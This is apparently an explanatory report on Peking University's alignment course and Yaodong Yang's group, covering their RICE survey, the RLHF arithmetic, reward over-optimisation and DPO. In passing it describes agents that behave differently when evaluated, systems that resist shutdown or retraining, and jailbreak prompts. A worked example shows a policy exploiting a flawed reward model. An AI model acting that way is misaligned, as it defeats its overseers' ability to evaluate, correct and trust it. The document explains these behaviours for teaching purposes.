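# AI alignment courses and teaching materials from Peking University's alignment research group

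## What does Peking University's alignment group teach, and to whom?

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. At Peking University in Beijing, a group led by the computer scientist Yaodong Yang researches and teaches alignment. The group has produced a university course called Large Language Models and Alignment, a long survey of the field, a tutorial at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, and open training code. The survey, tutorial and code are public. The main records of the course are a short entry in one teacher's course list and an announcement in a code repository, so its dates, content and even exact title are partly inferred.

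### The group

Yang earned his first degree at the University of Science and Technology of China, a master's at Imperial College London and a doctorate at University College London. He taught at King's College London before returning to China. His staff profile, Peking University's *Yaodong Yang*, lists his fields as reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and reward), game theory and multi-agent systems, in which several AI agents act in a shared environment. The profile doesn't mention alignment, but a later and more promotional description, Peking University's *LLM Safety Alignment Center*, does. It also lists a second post for Yang, as executive director of the university's Center for AI Safety and Governance. He seems to have come to alignment from reinforcement learning, and several of the group's best-known projects also grew out of that field.

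He works at the Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which Peking University founded in April 2019 as an independent unit. The institute's introduction, *About*, describes it as the hub for AI research across departments.

SCAI's *Yaodong YANG* (2023), a profile from a Singapore conference on AI, identifies Yang as the leader of the PKU Alignment and Interaction Lab, or PAIR Lab. The lab publishes code on GitHub as PKU-Alignment and describes its work there as alignment techniques that make large language models safer and less toxic. Its repositories include OmniSafe and Safety-Gymnasium, both for safe reinforcement learning, in which an agent must respect limits while pursuing reward. Outside the university, according to Berggruen Institute's *Yaodong Yang*, he is chief scientist for language-model safety at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and led alignment work on several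 Chinese models, including Baichuan2.

### The vocabulary of the field

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Pre-training is the first and by far the largest stage of building one. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts it to give a higher probability to the token that actually comes next.

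Qiang Sun, in *Training large language models*, a University of Toronto lecture, shows the arithmetic with a sentence about the world's highest mountain. The model puts a probability of 0.73 on the right next word and splits the rest, 0.18 and 0.09, between two wrong ones. The target is 1, 0 and 0. Training minimises the cross-entropy between the two rows of numbers. With one right answer, that quantity is simply the negative logarithm of the probability on the right word. Here it is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, and it falls to zero as the probability rises to 1. Over a whole text x₁, x₂, … the penalty is the sum

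L = −Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the model gives to token xₜ after reading everything before it.

After pre-training, a model continues text fluently but has no particular tendency to answer questions. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer instills this tendency by training the model further on example prompts with good answers, using the same kind of penalty as before. People have to supply the answers, which is slow and expensive.

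Preference learning requires less of annotators. They compare two or more answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the developer trains the model on many such judgements. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the most common version, the developer first trains a reward model, a second model that scores any answer by how much people would prefer it. The language model then learns to produce answers that score highly. Sun likens pre-training to preschool, fine-tuning to school and RLHF to work, because at work people give feedback rather than the correct answer.

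Practitioners often use "alignment" to mean only these later stages. For example, 1cademy's *Pre-train-then-align Method for LLM Development*, a study aid for a course on large language models, describes developers first pre-training a model, then "aligning" it to instructions and preferences. The definition at the start of this section is much broader, covering any AI system and any way its behavior might differ from what people want.

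The wider sense of alignment also includes scalable oversight and catastrophic risk. Preference learning works only if the annotator can tell which answer is better, and for a long mathematical proof or a very large program, that may be beyond any one person. Scalable oversight means methods of supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided. Catastrophic risk is the risk of very large-scale harm from AI, up to human extinction. A course can teach RLHF thoroughly without covering either subject.

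### The course

The strongest evidence for the course is *Teaching*, the course list on the website of its second teacher, Yixin Zhu. Zhu is an assistant professor at the university who also teaches cognitive reasoning and computer vision. His list gives the course's title as Large Language Models and Alignment, its codes as 04632041, PK04632041 and 10600023, and its teachers as Yang and Zhu. The course runs in the fall term and is for upper-division undergraduates (roughly the third and fourth years) and graduate students. Students at nearby Tsinghua University can take it through a cross-listing.

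Zhu describes the course's content in one line, listing the theory, algorithms and hardware of large language models, accelerated computing (running calculations on chips built for parallel arithmetic, such as graphics processors) "and more". The line doesn't mention oversight or risk. One catalogue line is weak evidence about a term of lectures, and "and more" could cover a lot. Still, the description fits a course on how engineers build and tune large models, with alignment at least partly in the narrow sense, better than one on the dangers of advanced AI.

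Judging by its first code, the alignment course is probably an elective in Peking University's undergraduate AI programme, which uses neighbouring numbers. In the university's course timetable for spring 2026, *北京大学课程表* (2026), Multi-Agent Systems has the code 04632034 and AI and Music has 04632035. Zhu does not explain the other two codes.

### The Tong Class and the other students

Those numbers refer to the Tong Class, named after the Chinese word for "general", as in "general artificial intelligence". The Institute for Artificial Intelligence runs it with Yuanpei College, an undergraduate college with a strong tradition of general education. Peking University's *A New Practice for Undergraduate Program in General AI* (2021) introduced it to the public as the project of the institute's dean, Song-Chun Zhu (not Yixin Zhu).

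A recruitment text from about the same time, Peking University's *为什么选择北大通用人工智能实验班* ("Why choose Peking University's experimental class in general AI"), describes a 140-credit degree. Students take calculus, linear algebra and probability, along with core courses in machine learning, natural language processing, computer vision, robotics, cognitive reasoning and multi-agent systems. They then choose four advanced electives. The list of special courses, written before ChatGPT, includes AI ethics and governance but nothing on alignment. If the plan is still broadly the same, Tong Class students who take the alignment course in their third or fourth year already have the mathematics for it and have probably trained models.

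The same text links to an announcement of a joint general-AI class with Tsinghua. This class is a likely reason for the cross-listing, though Zhu doesn't explain it.

Tong Class students are probably the core of the alignment course's undergraduate audience, but the course does not seem to be limited to them. Zhu limits his directed-research course to Tong Class students and describes Computer Vision I as a course for Tong Class and graduate students, but for the alignment course he refers to upper-division undergraduates in general.

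No enrolment figure for the alignment course is public. The closest comparison is Multi-Agent Systems, the undergraduate course for which Yang's teaching is best documented. It is a 3-credit, 51-hour elective for third-year AI students. Peking University's *北京大学课程表* (2025) listed 60 places in spring 2025, when Yang taught the course with Li Wenxin, and 50 a year later, when Yang taught it alone. Actual attendance may have differed. The alignment course could well draw more students, since it is open to graduate students and to a second university.

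### One course or two?

On 7 April 2025, the group announced that its training framework, Align-Anything, had become the homework platform for a Peking University course. The announcement is in PKU-Alignment's *Align Anything* (2024), the framework's introductory page. The group calls the course Large Language Models Basics and Alignment in English. The Chinese title, 《大模型基础与对齐》, means "foundations and alignment of large models". According to the Chinese text, the course is for bachelor's, master's and doctoral students. The group does not say who teaches it.

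Several things suggest that this is the course on Zhu's list. The titles differ by one word, and both courses teach undergraduates and graduates together. Yang teaches the course on Zhu's list and is the senior author of the paper behind this course's homework software. The hardware also partly matches, since Zhu says the course will cover hardware and PKU-Alignment says the homework runs on both Nvidia graphics processors and Huawei Ascend chips.

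These are most likely a single course under two slightly different names, though nobody involved has said so in public and the dates don't fit well. Zhu puts his course in the fall, but the group's announcement of 7 April came in the middle of the spring term, which had its 2025 examinations set for June. The announcement said the framework "now serves" the course, which sounds like a class in session. Perhaps Yang moved the course to spring, ran it twice in one academic year, or started a second course with a broader introduction to language models. The announcement could also have been about a fall course and come early or late.

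*引言* ("Introduction"), the opening lecture of a 2025 language-model course at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, lists "Alignment for LLMs" at Peking University among the new Chinese courses on large models. The lecturer, 刘鹏飞 (Liu Pengfei), called 2024 the first year of such courses and estimated that Chinese universities had added about 20 of them. He gave neither a teacher nor a term for the Peking University course, so his slide shows that an alignment course was known outside the university by early 2025, but not whether it was taught in fall or spring.

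### When did it run?

Zhu's entry for the course is dated 18 August 2024, shortly before that year's fall term. His other entries suggest that he updates the dates of at least some courses when a term approaches. Cognitive Reasoning, also a fall course, is dated 20 August 2025, and the directed-research course is dated 3 March 2026. He has kept the list up to date, with its newest entry from August 2026, but the alignment entry has not changed. The course therefore likely ran in fall 2024, and the April 2025 announcement suggests that it also ran in spring 2025.

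There is no direct evidence of the course being offered in the 2025–26 academic year or in fall 2026. Zhu still lists it among the fall courses he teaches, which is some evidence that it continues. Computer Vision I has also kept its August 2024 date, so an old date may mean only that Zhu had nothing to change.

The alignment course's absence from the official timetables for fall 2024, fall 2025 and spring 2026 is very weak evidence that it wasn't taught in those terms. Its code, 04632041, is in neither Peking University's *北京大学课程表* (2024), for fall 2024, nor Peking University's *北京大学课程表* (2025), for fall 2025. But both list undergraduate courses at Yuanpei College, and both stop at exactly fifteen rows, as does the spring 2026 timetable. Cognitive Reasoning and Computer Vision I, which Zhu describes as fall courses for the Tong Class, are also missing from both fall lists. Zhu says his directed-research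 course runs every semester, but it is missing from the fall 2024 and spring 2026 lists.

### What the public can see of the syllabus

Zhu's page *Large Language Models and Alignment*, where his website would give the course details, contains only its title. It has no lecture list, readings, grading scheme or names of teaching assistants. For the directed-research course, Zhu does list the room, two assistants with their office hours, and a set of objectives. The group's April 2025 announcement links to a separate website for the alignment course, so Zhu's page is probably empty because someone else looks after the course's materials, rather than because of any wish to keep them private.

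According to the announcement, students do homework using the group's own software. Neither Zhu nor the group has stated on these pages how much the homework counts, or whether there is an exam or a final project. No lecture recordings have been found either, so the group's survey, tutorials and code are the available sources for how it explains a given method. Inferring that the lectures explain it similarly is reasonable when the same people are behind both.

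Peking University has a fuller syllabus for a related course, Kun Yuan's Introduction to Foundation Models, which is easy to mistake for the missing alignment syllabus. Foundation models are large pre-trained models that developers adapt to many tasks. The course is separate, with its own staff, and nothing on its pages connects it to Yang's group. In spring 2026 it met twice a week for two hours. *PKU Class 2026 Spring* (Yuan, 2026) starts with linear regression and simple neural networks, then moves on to language models, and gives Stanford's natural language processing course as the reference.

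A year earlier, the course opened with more mathematics. *PKU Class 2025 Spring* (Yuan, 2025) began with an introduction to large language models and a lecture on the basics of machine learning. It then covered gradient descent, which adjusts a model's parameters step by step to reduce its error, followed by stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each step from a small sample of the data.

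## What does the group's alignment survey cover, and how do its English and Chinese versions differ?

The course may have no public syllabus, but Yang's group has published its own survey of the field. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) reviews research on topics from chatbot training to international regulation, in more than fifty pages before the references. Jiaming Ji is the first of its 25 authors, and the senior researchers listed at the end include Yang and Song-Chun Zhu, the dean behind the Tong Class. Ji, Yang and two of the others followed it with a much shorter paper in Chinese in 2024.

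### Editions and companion website

The group released the survey as a preprint in October 2023 and revised it several times, including in May 2024 and April 2025. The journal *ACM Computing Surveys* accepted it in September 2025. In an early abstract, Ji and colleagues opened with a public warning by AI experts about human extinction and promised a "beginner-friendly" review. The May 2024 abstract has neither. The text of that edition still covers extreme risks, so the authors probably shortened the abstract for space or tone.

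They also announced the survey on LessWrong, an online forum where people have long discussed alignment. In the announcement, *AI Alignment*, they said they hoped the survey would be a good starting point for AI researchers unfamiliar with the field. It draws mainly on academic references but includes some forum posts. One reader called it a "grab bag" and liked its short explanations of oversight methods.

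The companion website has tutorials, collections of papers and blog posts. Its menu follows the survey's structure. For example, the section on learning from feedback has pages on feedback, preference modelling, policy learning (how a system learns which actions to take) and scalable oversight. The *Scalable Oversight* page on Longterm Wiki, an outside reference site, has a copy of the oversight tutorial fetched on 20 March 2026, so at least that part of the website was still online then.

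The survey also has a GitHub repository. Its introductory page, PKU-Alignment's *AI Alignment* (2023), does little more than direct readers to the website and the paper and invite them to post questions. The group created the repository on 1 November 2023 and, as of May 2025, had not changed it since the following day. The repository also had no open questions. The group promised to update the materials continually, but any updates during that period were made elsewhere.

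### The four aims

Ji and colleagues acknowledge that alignment has no universally accepted definition. Even "human intentions" is vague, because the human could be one user or all of humanity, and the intention could be a literal order, an underlying wish or a preference inferred from behavior. They therefore describe an aligned system by four properties: robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality (RICE). They regard these as intermediate objectives that serve alignment, and list them in no particular order.

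Robustness means that a system stays capable and keeps pursuing its intended objective in unfamiliar situations and under attack. In a typical failure, a chatbot refuses a harmful request but complies when the user rewrites it as a jailbreak prompt, which is worded to get around the refusal.

Interpretability means that people can understand an AI system's inner reasoning, and that the reasoning it shows them is truthful. Without it, testers can judge a system only by its behavior, which can mislead them. In one experiment with simulated evolution, the agents became able to distinguish the evaluation environment from the training environment and reproduced more slowly during evaluation, so the measured reproduction rate was too low. To address this problem, Ji and colleagues suggest making systems honest in the first place and building tools to examine the concepts and mechanisms inside a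 neural network.

Controllability means that people can direct a system, intervene in what it does and correct it. A system is not controllable if it resists when its operators try to shut it down or change its objective. The survey uses the standard term "corrigibility" for the absence of such resistance. Controllability also includes human supervision during training, which scalable oversight addresses.

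Ethicality means that a system follows moral and other social norms. The usual example of failure is bias, such as facial recognition that is much less accurate for some groups than others.

This fourth aim is the hardest to define. Ji and colleagues summarize it as adherence to "global moral standards", but a few pages later they accept that universally consistent human values may not exist. They cite the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose questionnaires in 20 countries identified ten values that people recognize across cultures, but caution that such findings may not hold for all times and places. Even if the ten values are universal, developers still have to decide what to do when two of them conflict, or when two countries rank them differently. The survey's most practical suggestion is to borrow from social choice theory, the mathematics of combining many people's preferences into one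 decision, so that preference training represents everyone fairly. Experiments with this were at an early stage when the survey was written.

### Forward and backward alignment

RICE describes the system that developers want, and the other half of the framework describes how to achieve it. Ji and colleagues start with "alignment requirements", which specify the kinds of robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality a system needs, in which settings, and how to measure them. Forward alignment means training a system to meet these requirements, while backward alignment means checking whether it does, governing its use and revising the requirements.

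Forward alignment has two parts. The first, learning from feedback, takes the system's inputs as fixed and covers how to give and use feedback on its behavior. The feedback can be a label (the correct output), a reward (a score), a demonstration or a comparison between outputs. RLHF, which uses comparisons, is the main example for language models.

The second part, learning under distribution shift, deals with inputs that differ from those in training. The central problem is goal misgeneralization. A system might learn to follow people's real intentions or to win their approval by any means, and the two goals can produce the same behavior on the training data. Developers find out which goal the system learned only when it encounters a situation where the two lead to different behavior. A system can also cause the shift, as when a recommender system gradually changes its users' tastes.

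Developers can respond by changing either the training algorithm or the data. Risk Extrapolation changes the algorithm to penalize a model for performing much better on some groups of training data than on others. Adversarial training changes the data by adding inputs designed to make the model fail. Cooperative training exposes a system to other agents, because behavior that is harmless in isolation can do damage in a group. The survey's example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when interactions between automated traders contributed to a sudden, temporary collapse in share prices.

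Backward alignment also has two parts, assurance and governance. Assurance means gathering evidence about a system's alignment through safety evaluations, interpretability tools, checks on its values, and red teaming, in which testers try to make it misbehave. Tests can't reproduce the real world's full complexity, so governance is also needed. It includes government regulation, AI companies' rules for themselves, and third-party audits.

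The survey joins the two halves in a cycle. What people learn in backward alignment changes the requirements, which starts another round of training. Ji and colleagues want evaluation and governance before, during and after training, and again after release, so "backward" doesn't mean that this work happens only after training.

The survey presents this scheme as an improvement on the older and more popular division of the field into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means that the objective given to a system matches what its designers want, and inner alignment means that the system's behavior reflects that objective. Critics had complained that people use these terms to mean different things, and that the split creates unnecessary problems. Learning from feedback corresponds roughly to outer alignment and learning under distribution shift to inner alignment, while assurance and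 governance go beyond both.

The newer scheme is clearly better for teaching because its parts are activities. A student can see who does red teaming and at what stage, which is much harder with "inner alignment". But the boundaries between the parts are still loose. Red teaming counts as assurance when it produces evidence about a system, but the same attacks can be used in adversarial training, which is forward alignment.

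### An example: one chatbot, two rounds

Suppose a developer follows the survey's stages to build a chatbot that answers health questions. The developer first writes the requirements. The chatbot must refuse to recommend dangerous doses, even when a user disguises the request, and it must give the real reasons for its advice. Staff must be able to stop or correct it, and it must serve all groups of patients equally well.

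The developer trains the chatbot on doctors' answers, then asks annotators to choose between pairs of the chatbot's answers. The annotators tend to prefer reassuring answers, so the chatbot might be learning either to inform patients or to comfort them, and both work equally well on the training questions. To prepare the chatbot for a wider range of users, the developer adds oddly worded questions and jailbreak prompts.

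Before release, testers play patients who have wrongly diagnosed themselves, and the chatbot agrees with them, which comforts them but leaves them misinformed. The developer fixes the worst cases and releases the chatbot. A regulator requires companies to report harmful advice, and the reports soon show a second fault: people who write in a regional dialect get worse answers.

The developer revises the requirements so that the chatbot must contradict a mistaken self-diagnosis and reach a minimum accuracy in each dialect. For the second round of training, the developer recruits annotators who speak the dialect and adds comparisons in which the less welcome answer is the better one. The testers repeat their tests after this training.

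According to the survey, the cycle repeats until the system reaches "a sufficient level of alignment". This is the vaguest part of the scheme, because what counts as sufficient depends on the requirements, which change in every round. With the health chatbot, someone has to decide how many wrong answers are acceptable, and a developer in a hurry to release it has a reason to set that number high.

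### The survey and the Chinese paper side by side

*Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment* (2024) presented the same framework in Chinese at CCL, China's national conference on computational linguistics, in Taiyuan in July 2024. Its only authors are Ji, Qiu, Boyuan Chen and Yang. The paper is 21 pages long with references and appeared in the conference's volume of surveys.

| Part | Chinese term | English survey (May 2024 edition) | Chinese paper |
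|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from feedback | 从反馈中学习 | 16 pages | About 2 pages |
| Learning under distribution shift | 在分布偏移下学习 | 7 pages | One paragraph |
| Assurance | 对齐保证 | 13 pages | About 1 page |
| Governance | 人工智能治理 | 5 pages | Just over 1 page, followed by discussions of values and misuse |

The English survey has 41 pages on its four parts, with 23 on forward alignment and 18 on backward alignment. Learning from feedback takes up almost two-fifths of those pages, and governance about an eighth. The introduction, which contains RICE and the cycle, takes up another 13 pages. A course with the same proportions as the four parts would spend nearly half its time on evaluation, interpretability and regulation, an emphasis that isn't apparent from the catalogue line about theory, algorithms and hardware. The page counts come from the survey's table of contents, so they are accurate to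 about a page, and the April 2025 edition may differ slightly.

In the Chinese paper, Ji and colleagues keep RICE, the cycle and the four parts. Their definitions of the four aims are close to translations of the English ones, but under controllability they add a question about how people could guide the training of AI systems more capable than themselves. They leave out much of the surrounding argument, including the comparison with inner and outer alignment and the four kinds of feedback, and go directly to RLHF.

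Distribution shift loses the most detail in the shorter Chinese version, where one paragraph names the main problems and methods without explaining how any of the methods work. The Chinese version also moves the discussion of human values from the introduction, where it appears in the English survey, to the end, after governance.

More of the governance material survives, partly because the survey gives a good deal of space to the dispute over open models, whose weights anyone can download and modify. Supporters believe that more users will find more faults, and that openness spreads control over the technology. Opponents worry that people will retrain the models for harmful purposes. They also cite researchers who developed jailbreak texts on the open model Vicuna and found that the same texts worked on closed chatbots, including ChatGPT. According to Ji and colleagues, the prevailing view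 was that releasing the models of 2024 did not yet pose a major risk, but that precautions were necessary.

Some translations shift the meaning a little. Alignment is 对齐, an everyday word for lining things up, and controllability (可控性) is equally direct. Scalable oversight is 可扩展监督. Robustness is 鲁棒性, which imitates the sound of "robust", so the characters don't help a beginner much with the meaning. Ethicality is 道德性, from the word for morality, although the survey defines it to include other social norms. The "ethics" in machine ethics is a different word, 伦理.

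The Chinese version translates "forward alignment" and "backward alignment" literally, as 前向对齐 and 后向对齐. It translates "assurance" as 保证, which usually means "guarantee" and is stronger than the English term. A student who saw only the heading might expect proof that a system is aligned, but the text under it describes measurement and testing. The introduction also mistranslates "power-seeking" as 权利寻求, or "rights-seeking". The Chinese words for "rights" and "power" are both pronounced *quánlì*, and the correct one appears later.

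The group's survey writing is bilingual in the sense that it includes a long survey in English and a condensed paper in Chinese. It is unclear whether a complete Chinese translation of the survey exists. The Chinese abstract refers readers to the English preprint for fuller discussion, which is consistent with there being no translation but doesn't rule one out.

### Does RICE improve on "helpful, honest, harmless"?

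Many developers already used a simpler standard from Amanda Askell and colleagues, who proposed in 2021 that an AI assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. Ji and colleagues consider this a narrow idea of safety and present RICE as extending it, mainly through robustness and controllability.

Those two additions are worthwhile because an assistant could give helpful, honest and harmless answers to every question in a test and still give in to a jailbreak or resist an attempt to retrain it. If "harmless" is defined broadly enough to rule out both failures, developers still need to spell out what it covers before they can test for it, and RICE spells out some of this.

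The older standard also includes helpfulness, which has no obvious place in RICE. Harmlessness fits under ethicality, and honesty fits partly under interpretability, which requires truthful reasoning. The closest match for helpfulness is controllability, because people should be able to direct what a system does, but a chatbot can follow directions and still give poor answers. A developer who used RICE alone would have no separate measure of whether the product was useful.

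The group uses both RICE and the older standard, which asks models to be helpful, harmless and honest. In the Chinese paper, Ji and colleagues credit RLHF with giving language models these three qualities. They thus treat the older standard as a description of what preference training can instill, while RICE applies to a system throughout its lifecycle. Peking University lists both standards among the achievements of Yang's team. This overstates the team's role, since the team's own survey attributes the older standard to Askell and colleagues.

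The four aims overlap. *AI Alignment* includes a table that matches 24 methods and areas of research to the aims they serve, and only five of the 24 serve a single aim. Three of those five are algorithms for coping with distribution shift, which serve only robustness. RLHF contributes mainly to controllability and ethicality and, to a lesser extent, to robustness. Every form of governance in the table contributes to all four aims.

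Individual failures show the same overlap. A chatbot that produces racist abuse in response to a jailbreak prompt has failed at both robustness and ethicality. RICE therefore works better as a checklist for developers than as a way to sort problems. It would be a poor basis for a score, because one fault could count twice.

Later writers have mostly adopted or adjusted the scheme. *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (2024) recommends going beyond interpretability to explainability. On this view, a system should have an internal model of what its actions cause, so that it can explain why it expects a particular action to threaten a particular human value, rather than leaving people to interpret its behavior from outside. Such a model would also help with controllability and, in part, with ethicality. If this is right, the aims overlap for a deeper reason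 than the table suggests, because several of them depend on the same ability. The distinction between interpretability and explainability is awkward to make in the Chinese paper's vocabulary, since 可解释性 can mean either.

Not everyone counts all four aims as part of alignment. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models* (2024) contrasts the survey with an earlier scheme that treats robustness and monitoring as safety problems separate from aligning a system with human values. The disagreement is partly over words, but it affects what a course called "alignment" has to include. For example, a lecture on adversarial attacks fits the group's definition of alignment but belongs to a neighbouring subject under the narrower one.

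Neither paper tests RICE in practice, for example by checking whether developers who use it catch more faults than those who use the older standard. The case for the framework depends on how well it organizes the literature.

### Is the survey assigned reading?

No public document shows that the course requires students to read the survey in either language. Zhu lists no readings, and the survey and the Chinese paper do not mention the course. The evidence that students read it is circumstantial. Yang teaches the course and is an author of both texts, the group first described the survey as suitable for beginners, and the website has tutorials on the same topics. Zhu, however, is not among the 25 authors. Students probably at least encounter RICE and the alignment cycle in some form.

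## How is learning from human preferences taught?

The fullest public outline of how the group teaches learning from human preferences is a conference tutorial, *Alignment Methods for Large Language Models*. Yang and Mingzhi Wang, a research assistant at the Institute for Artificial Intelligence, planned it as an introduction for researchers and practitioners at ICML in July 2025. The tutorial is not the syllabus of the Peking University course, but the two probably overlap somewhat, since Yang is involved in both.

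A week before the conference, AIhub's *What's on the programme at ICML2025* (2025) still listed the session among the 12 tutorials for Monday 14 July, but ICML then announced its cancellation without giving a reason. The tutorial's page, ICML's *CANCELED*, now has little more than the abstract. The outline is still public, and its four main parts cover alignment with reward models, without reward models, with general preference models, and with verifiers.

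The outline lists topics but not arguments. Some of the arguments appear in two other texts from the group, the Chinese survey paper and Chen (2025), a set of slides on reasoning models titled *DeepSeek-R1 \ Kimi 1.5 及类强推理模型开发解读* ("Interpreting the development of DeepSeek-R1, Kimi 1.5 and similar strong reasoning models"). Boyuan Chen entered the Tong Class in 2022 and is a co-author of the Chinese paper.

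### From comparisons to scores

In the version of RLHF that Ji and colleagues describe, the SFT model writes the pairs of answers that annotators compare. Annotators provide choices, but a reward model has to produce numbers. The usual link between the two is the Bradley-Terry model, an older statistical formula for ranking things from paired comparisons. If answer A has reward r(A) and answer B has reward r(B), the probability that a person prefers A is

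P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The sigmoid function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability. The probability is one half when the rewards are equal and approaches 1 as A's reward advantage grows.

Suppose the reward model gives A 1.2 and B 0.2. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that people prefer A is 1 / (1 + e^−1), or about 0.73. If the annotator chose A, the penalty is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the annotator chose B, the penalty is −ln 0.27, about 1.31, and training pushes A's score down and B's up. Pre-training uses the same penalty formula. The push is proportional to the probability the reward model gave to the option the annotator didn't choose, so it is much stronger after a surprising choice (0.73) than after an expected one (0.27).

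The probability in this formula depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Rewards of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same probability as rewards of 1.2 and 0.2, so a reward of 1.2 means nothing by itself.

Annotators often disagree, and the formula represents their disagreement as a smaller gap between the scores. If 7 of 10 annotators prefer A, the average penalty is lowest when the predicted probability that A is preferred is 0.7, which requires a gap of ln(0.7/0.3), about 0.85. Ten people who all found the choice close could produce the same gap as seven who were certain of A and three who were just as certain of B, so the reward model can't distinguish the two cases. Some of these conflicts arise because the more helpful answer is also the more harmful one, which is why the group's own Safe RLHF scores harm with a separate cost model.

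### Training the language model against the scores

In the last stage of RLHF, researchers call the language model the policy, because it determines which "action" (here, which answer) the system takes. Ji and colleagues give the policy a single reward at the end of each answer and subtract a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model. The aim is to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − β ln( π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ),

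where x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives the answer, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the SFT model gave it. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy has become four times as likely to write an answer with a reward of 1.2, and β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × ln 4, or 0.14, and the net reward is 1.06. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Developers can add another term that rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary pre-training text, so that it keeps its general abilities.

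The standard algorithm for this stage is proximal policy optimization (PPO). It uses a policy, which writes a batch of answers, and a value model, which predicts how much reward will follow at each point in an answer. The advantage is the reward that actually followed minus the predicted reward. PPO makes tokens more likely if their advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

PPO also limits how much the policy can gain from one batch. With a typical limit of 20 per cent, if a token had a probability of 0.10 when the policy wrote the answer, the policy gains nothing more by raising it above 0.12. This keeps the change in each round of training small, while the KL penalty restrains the policy's total distance from the SFT model over all the rounds.

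PPO uses a lot of memory because the developer has to keep the policy, the SFT model, the reward model and the value model loaded. Chen notes that the value model is usually about as large as the policy. It is also awkward to train because it must make a prediction for every token, while the reward model typically gives a reward only at the last one.

### Reward over-optimisation

Ji and colleagues add the KL penalty to reduce reward over-optimisation. A reward model approximates human judgement and is fitted to the kinds of answers the SFT model tends to write. A policy optimised hard for high scores will eventually produce answers where the approximation is wrong.

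Some arithmetic shows how quickly this can happen. For a given reward model, the policy that maximises the penalised objective is

π*(y|x) = π_SFT(y|x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best policy takes the SFT model's probabilities, multiplies each by e^(r/β) and rescales them. A small β therefore magnifies differences in reward enormously.

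Imagine an SFT model that writes good answers half the time. They have a true quality of 2, and the reward model correctly gives them 2. Nearly all the other answers are poor, with a quality and a reward of 0. But once in a thousand times the model writes a confident fabrication, with a true quality of −1, and the reward model mistakenly gives it 5. The best policy then depends on β as follows:

| Policy | Share of fabrications | Average reward | Average true quality |
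|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.1% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| β = 1 | 3% | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| β = 0.5 | 44% | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| β = 0.25 | 99.7% | 5.0 | −1.0 |

The average reward rises in every row, while true quality improves at first and then collapses. A developer who watched only the reward would think training was going very well. A larger β would prevent the collapse, but it would also keep the policy close to the SFT model's ordinary behavior and leave the reward model's mistake uncorrected. To correct the mistake, someone has to notice the fabrications and collect comparisons that include them.

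The same formula shows how a minority's preferred answer can nearly disappear. Suppose the SFT model was equally likely to write the two answers that split annotators 7 to 3. With β = 1, the best policy writes them in a ratio of 7 to 3, matching the annotators. With β = 0.1, the ratio is (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1, so the policy almost never writes the answer that three in ten people preferred. This happens because the policy is trained to maximise the reward model's score, even though the reward model predicts the annotators' choices perfectly. The example gives a concrete reason to look for fairer ways of combining preferences, which the survey discusses.

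### Direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the same comparisons and has the same objective, but needs no reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov and colleagues introduced it in May 2023. Lambert says in *Lecture 6* that many groups were struggling at the time to reproduce RLHF with open code, and that most supposedly aligned models had gone through SFT only. Researchers needed until about autumn to find data and settings that made DPO work well.

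The derivation starts from the RLHF objective. Substituting the formula for π* turns the penalised reward of an answer into

β ln Z(x) − β ln( π(y|x) / π*(y|x) ).

The term with Z(x) is the same for every policy. The average of the other logarithm is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. So π* is the best policy.

The next step is to solve the formula for the reward:

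r(x, y) = β ln( π*(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) + β ln Z(x).

Apart from Z(x), this expresses the reward entirely in terms of probabilities that language models assign. Computing Z(x) would require a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which is infeasible. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and both answers respond to the same prompt, so β ln Z(x) cancels. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) describes this cancellation as a key advantage of DPO.

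What remains is to put the policy under training in the place of π* and apply the reward model's penalty directly to it. With y₁ for the answer that the annotator preferred and y₂ for the other, the DPO loss is

−ln σ( β ln( π(y₁|x) / π_SFT(y₁|x) ) − β ln( π(y₂|x) / π_SFT(y₂|x) ) ).

*Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges* (2024) uses the same expression and notes that the reference model is usually the SFT model but can be another. Training becomes a classification problem in which the preferred answer in each pair should gain more probability, relative to the SFT model, than the other answer.

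Whole answers have tiny probabilities, so it is easier to work with their natural logarithms. Suppose that, for one pair of answers with β = 0.1, training has raised the preferred answer from −40 to −38, a gain of 2, and lowered the other from −35 to −38, a drop of 3. The difference between these changes is 5, and multiplying by β gives 0.5. The sigmoid of 0.5 is about 0.62, so the loss is −ln 0.62, or about 0.47. Before training, both changes were zero, so the sigmoid was 0.5 and the loss was 0.69. The DPO loss depends only on these changes, so it is not higher because the preferred answer started out far less likely than the other.

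### The limits of DPO and the case for fresh answers

The tutorial's outline has an entry on the limitations of direct alignment algorithms such as DPO. The same example illustrates one of the best-known limitations. Suppose training instead lowered the preferred answer from −40 to −43 and the other from −35 to −43. The changes are −3 and −8, so the difference is still 5 and the loss is still 0.47. But the policy is now about a twentieth as likely as before to write the preferred answer. The lost probability has gone to answers outside the pair, whose quality the comparison doesn't measure.

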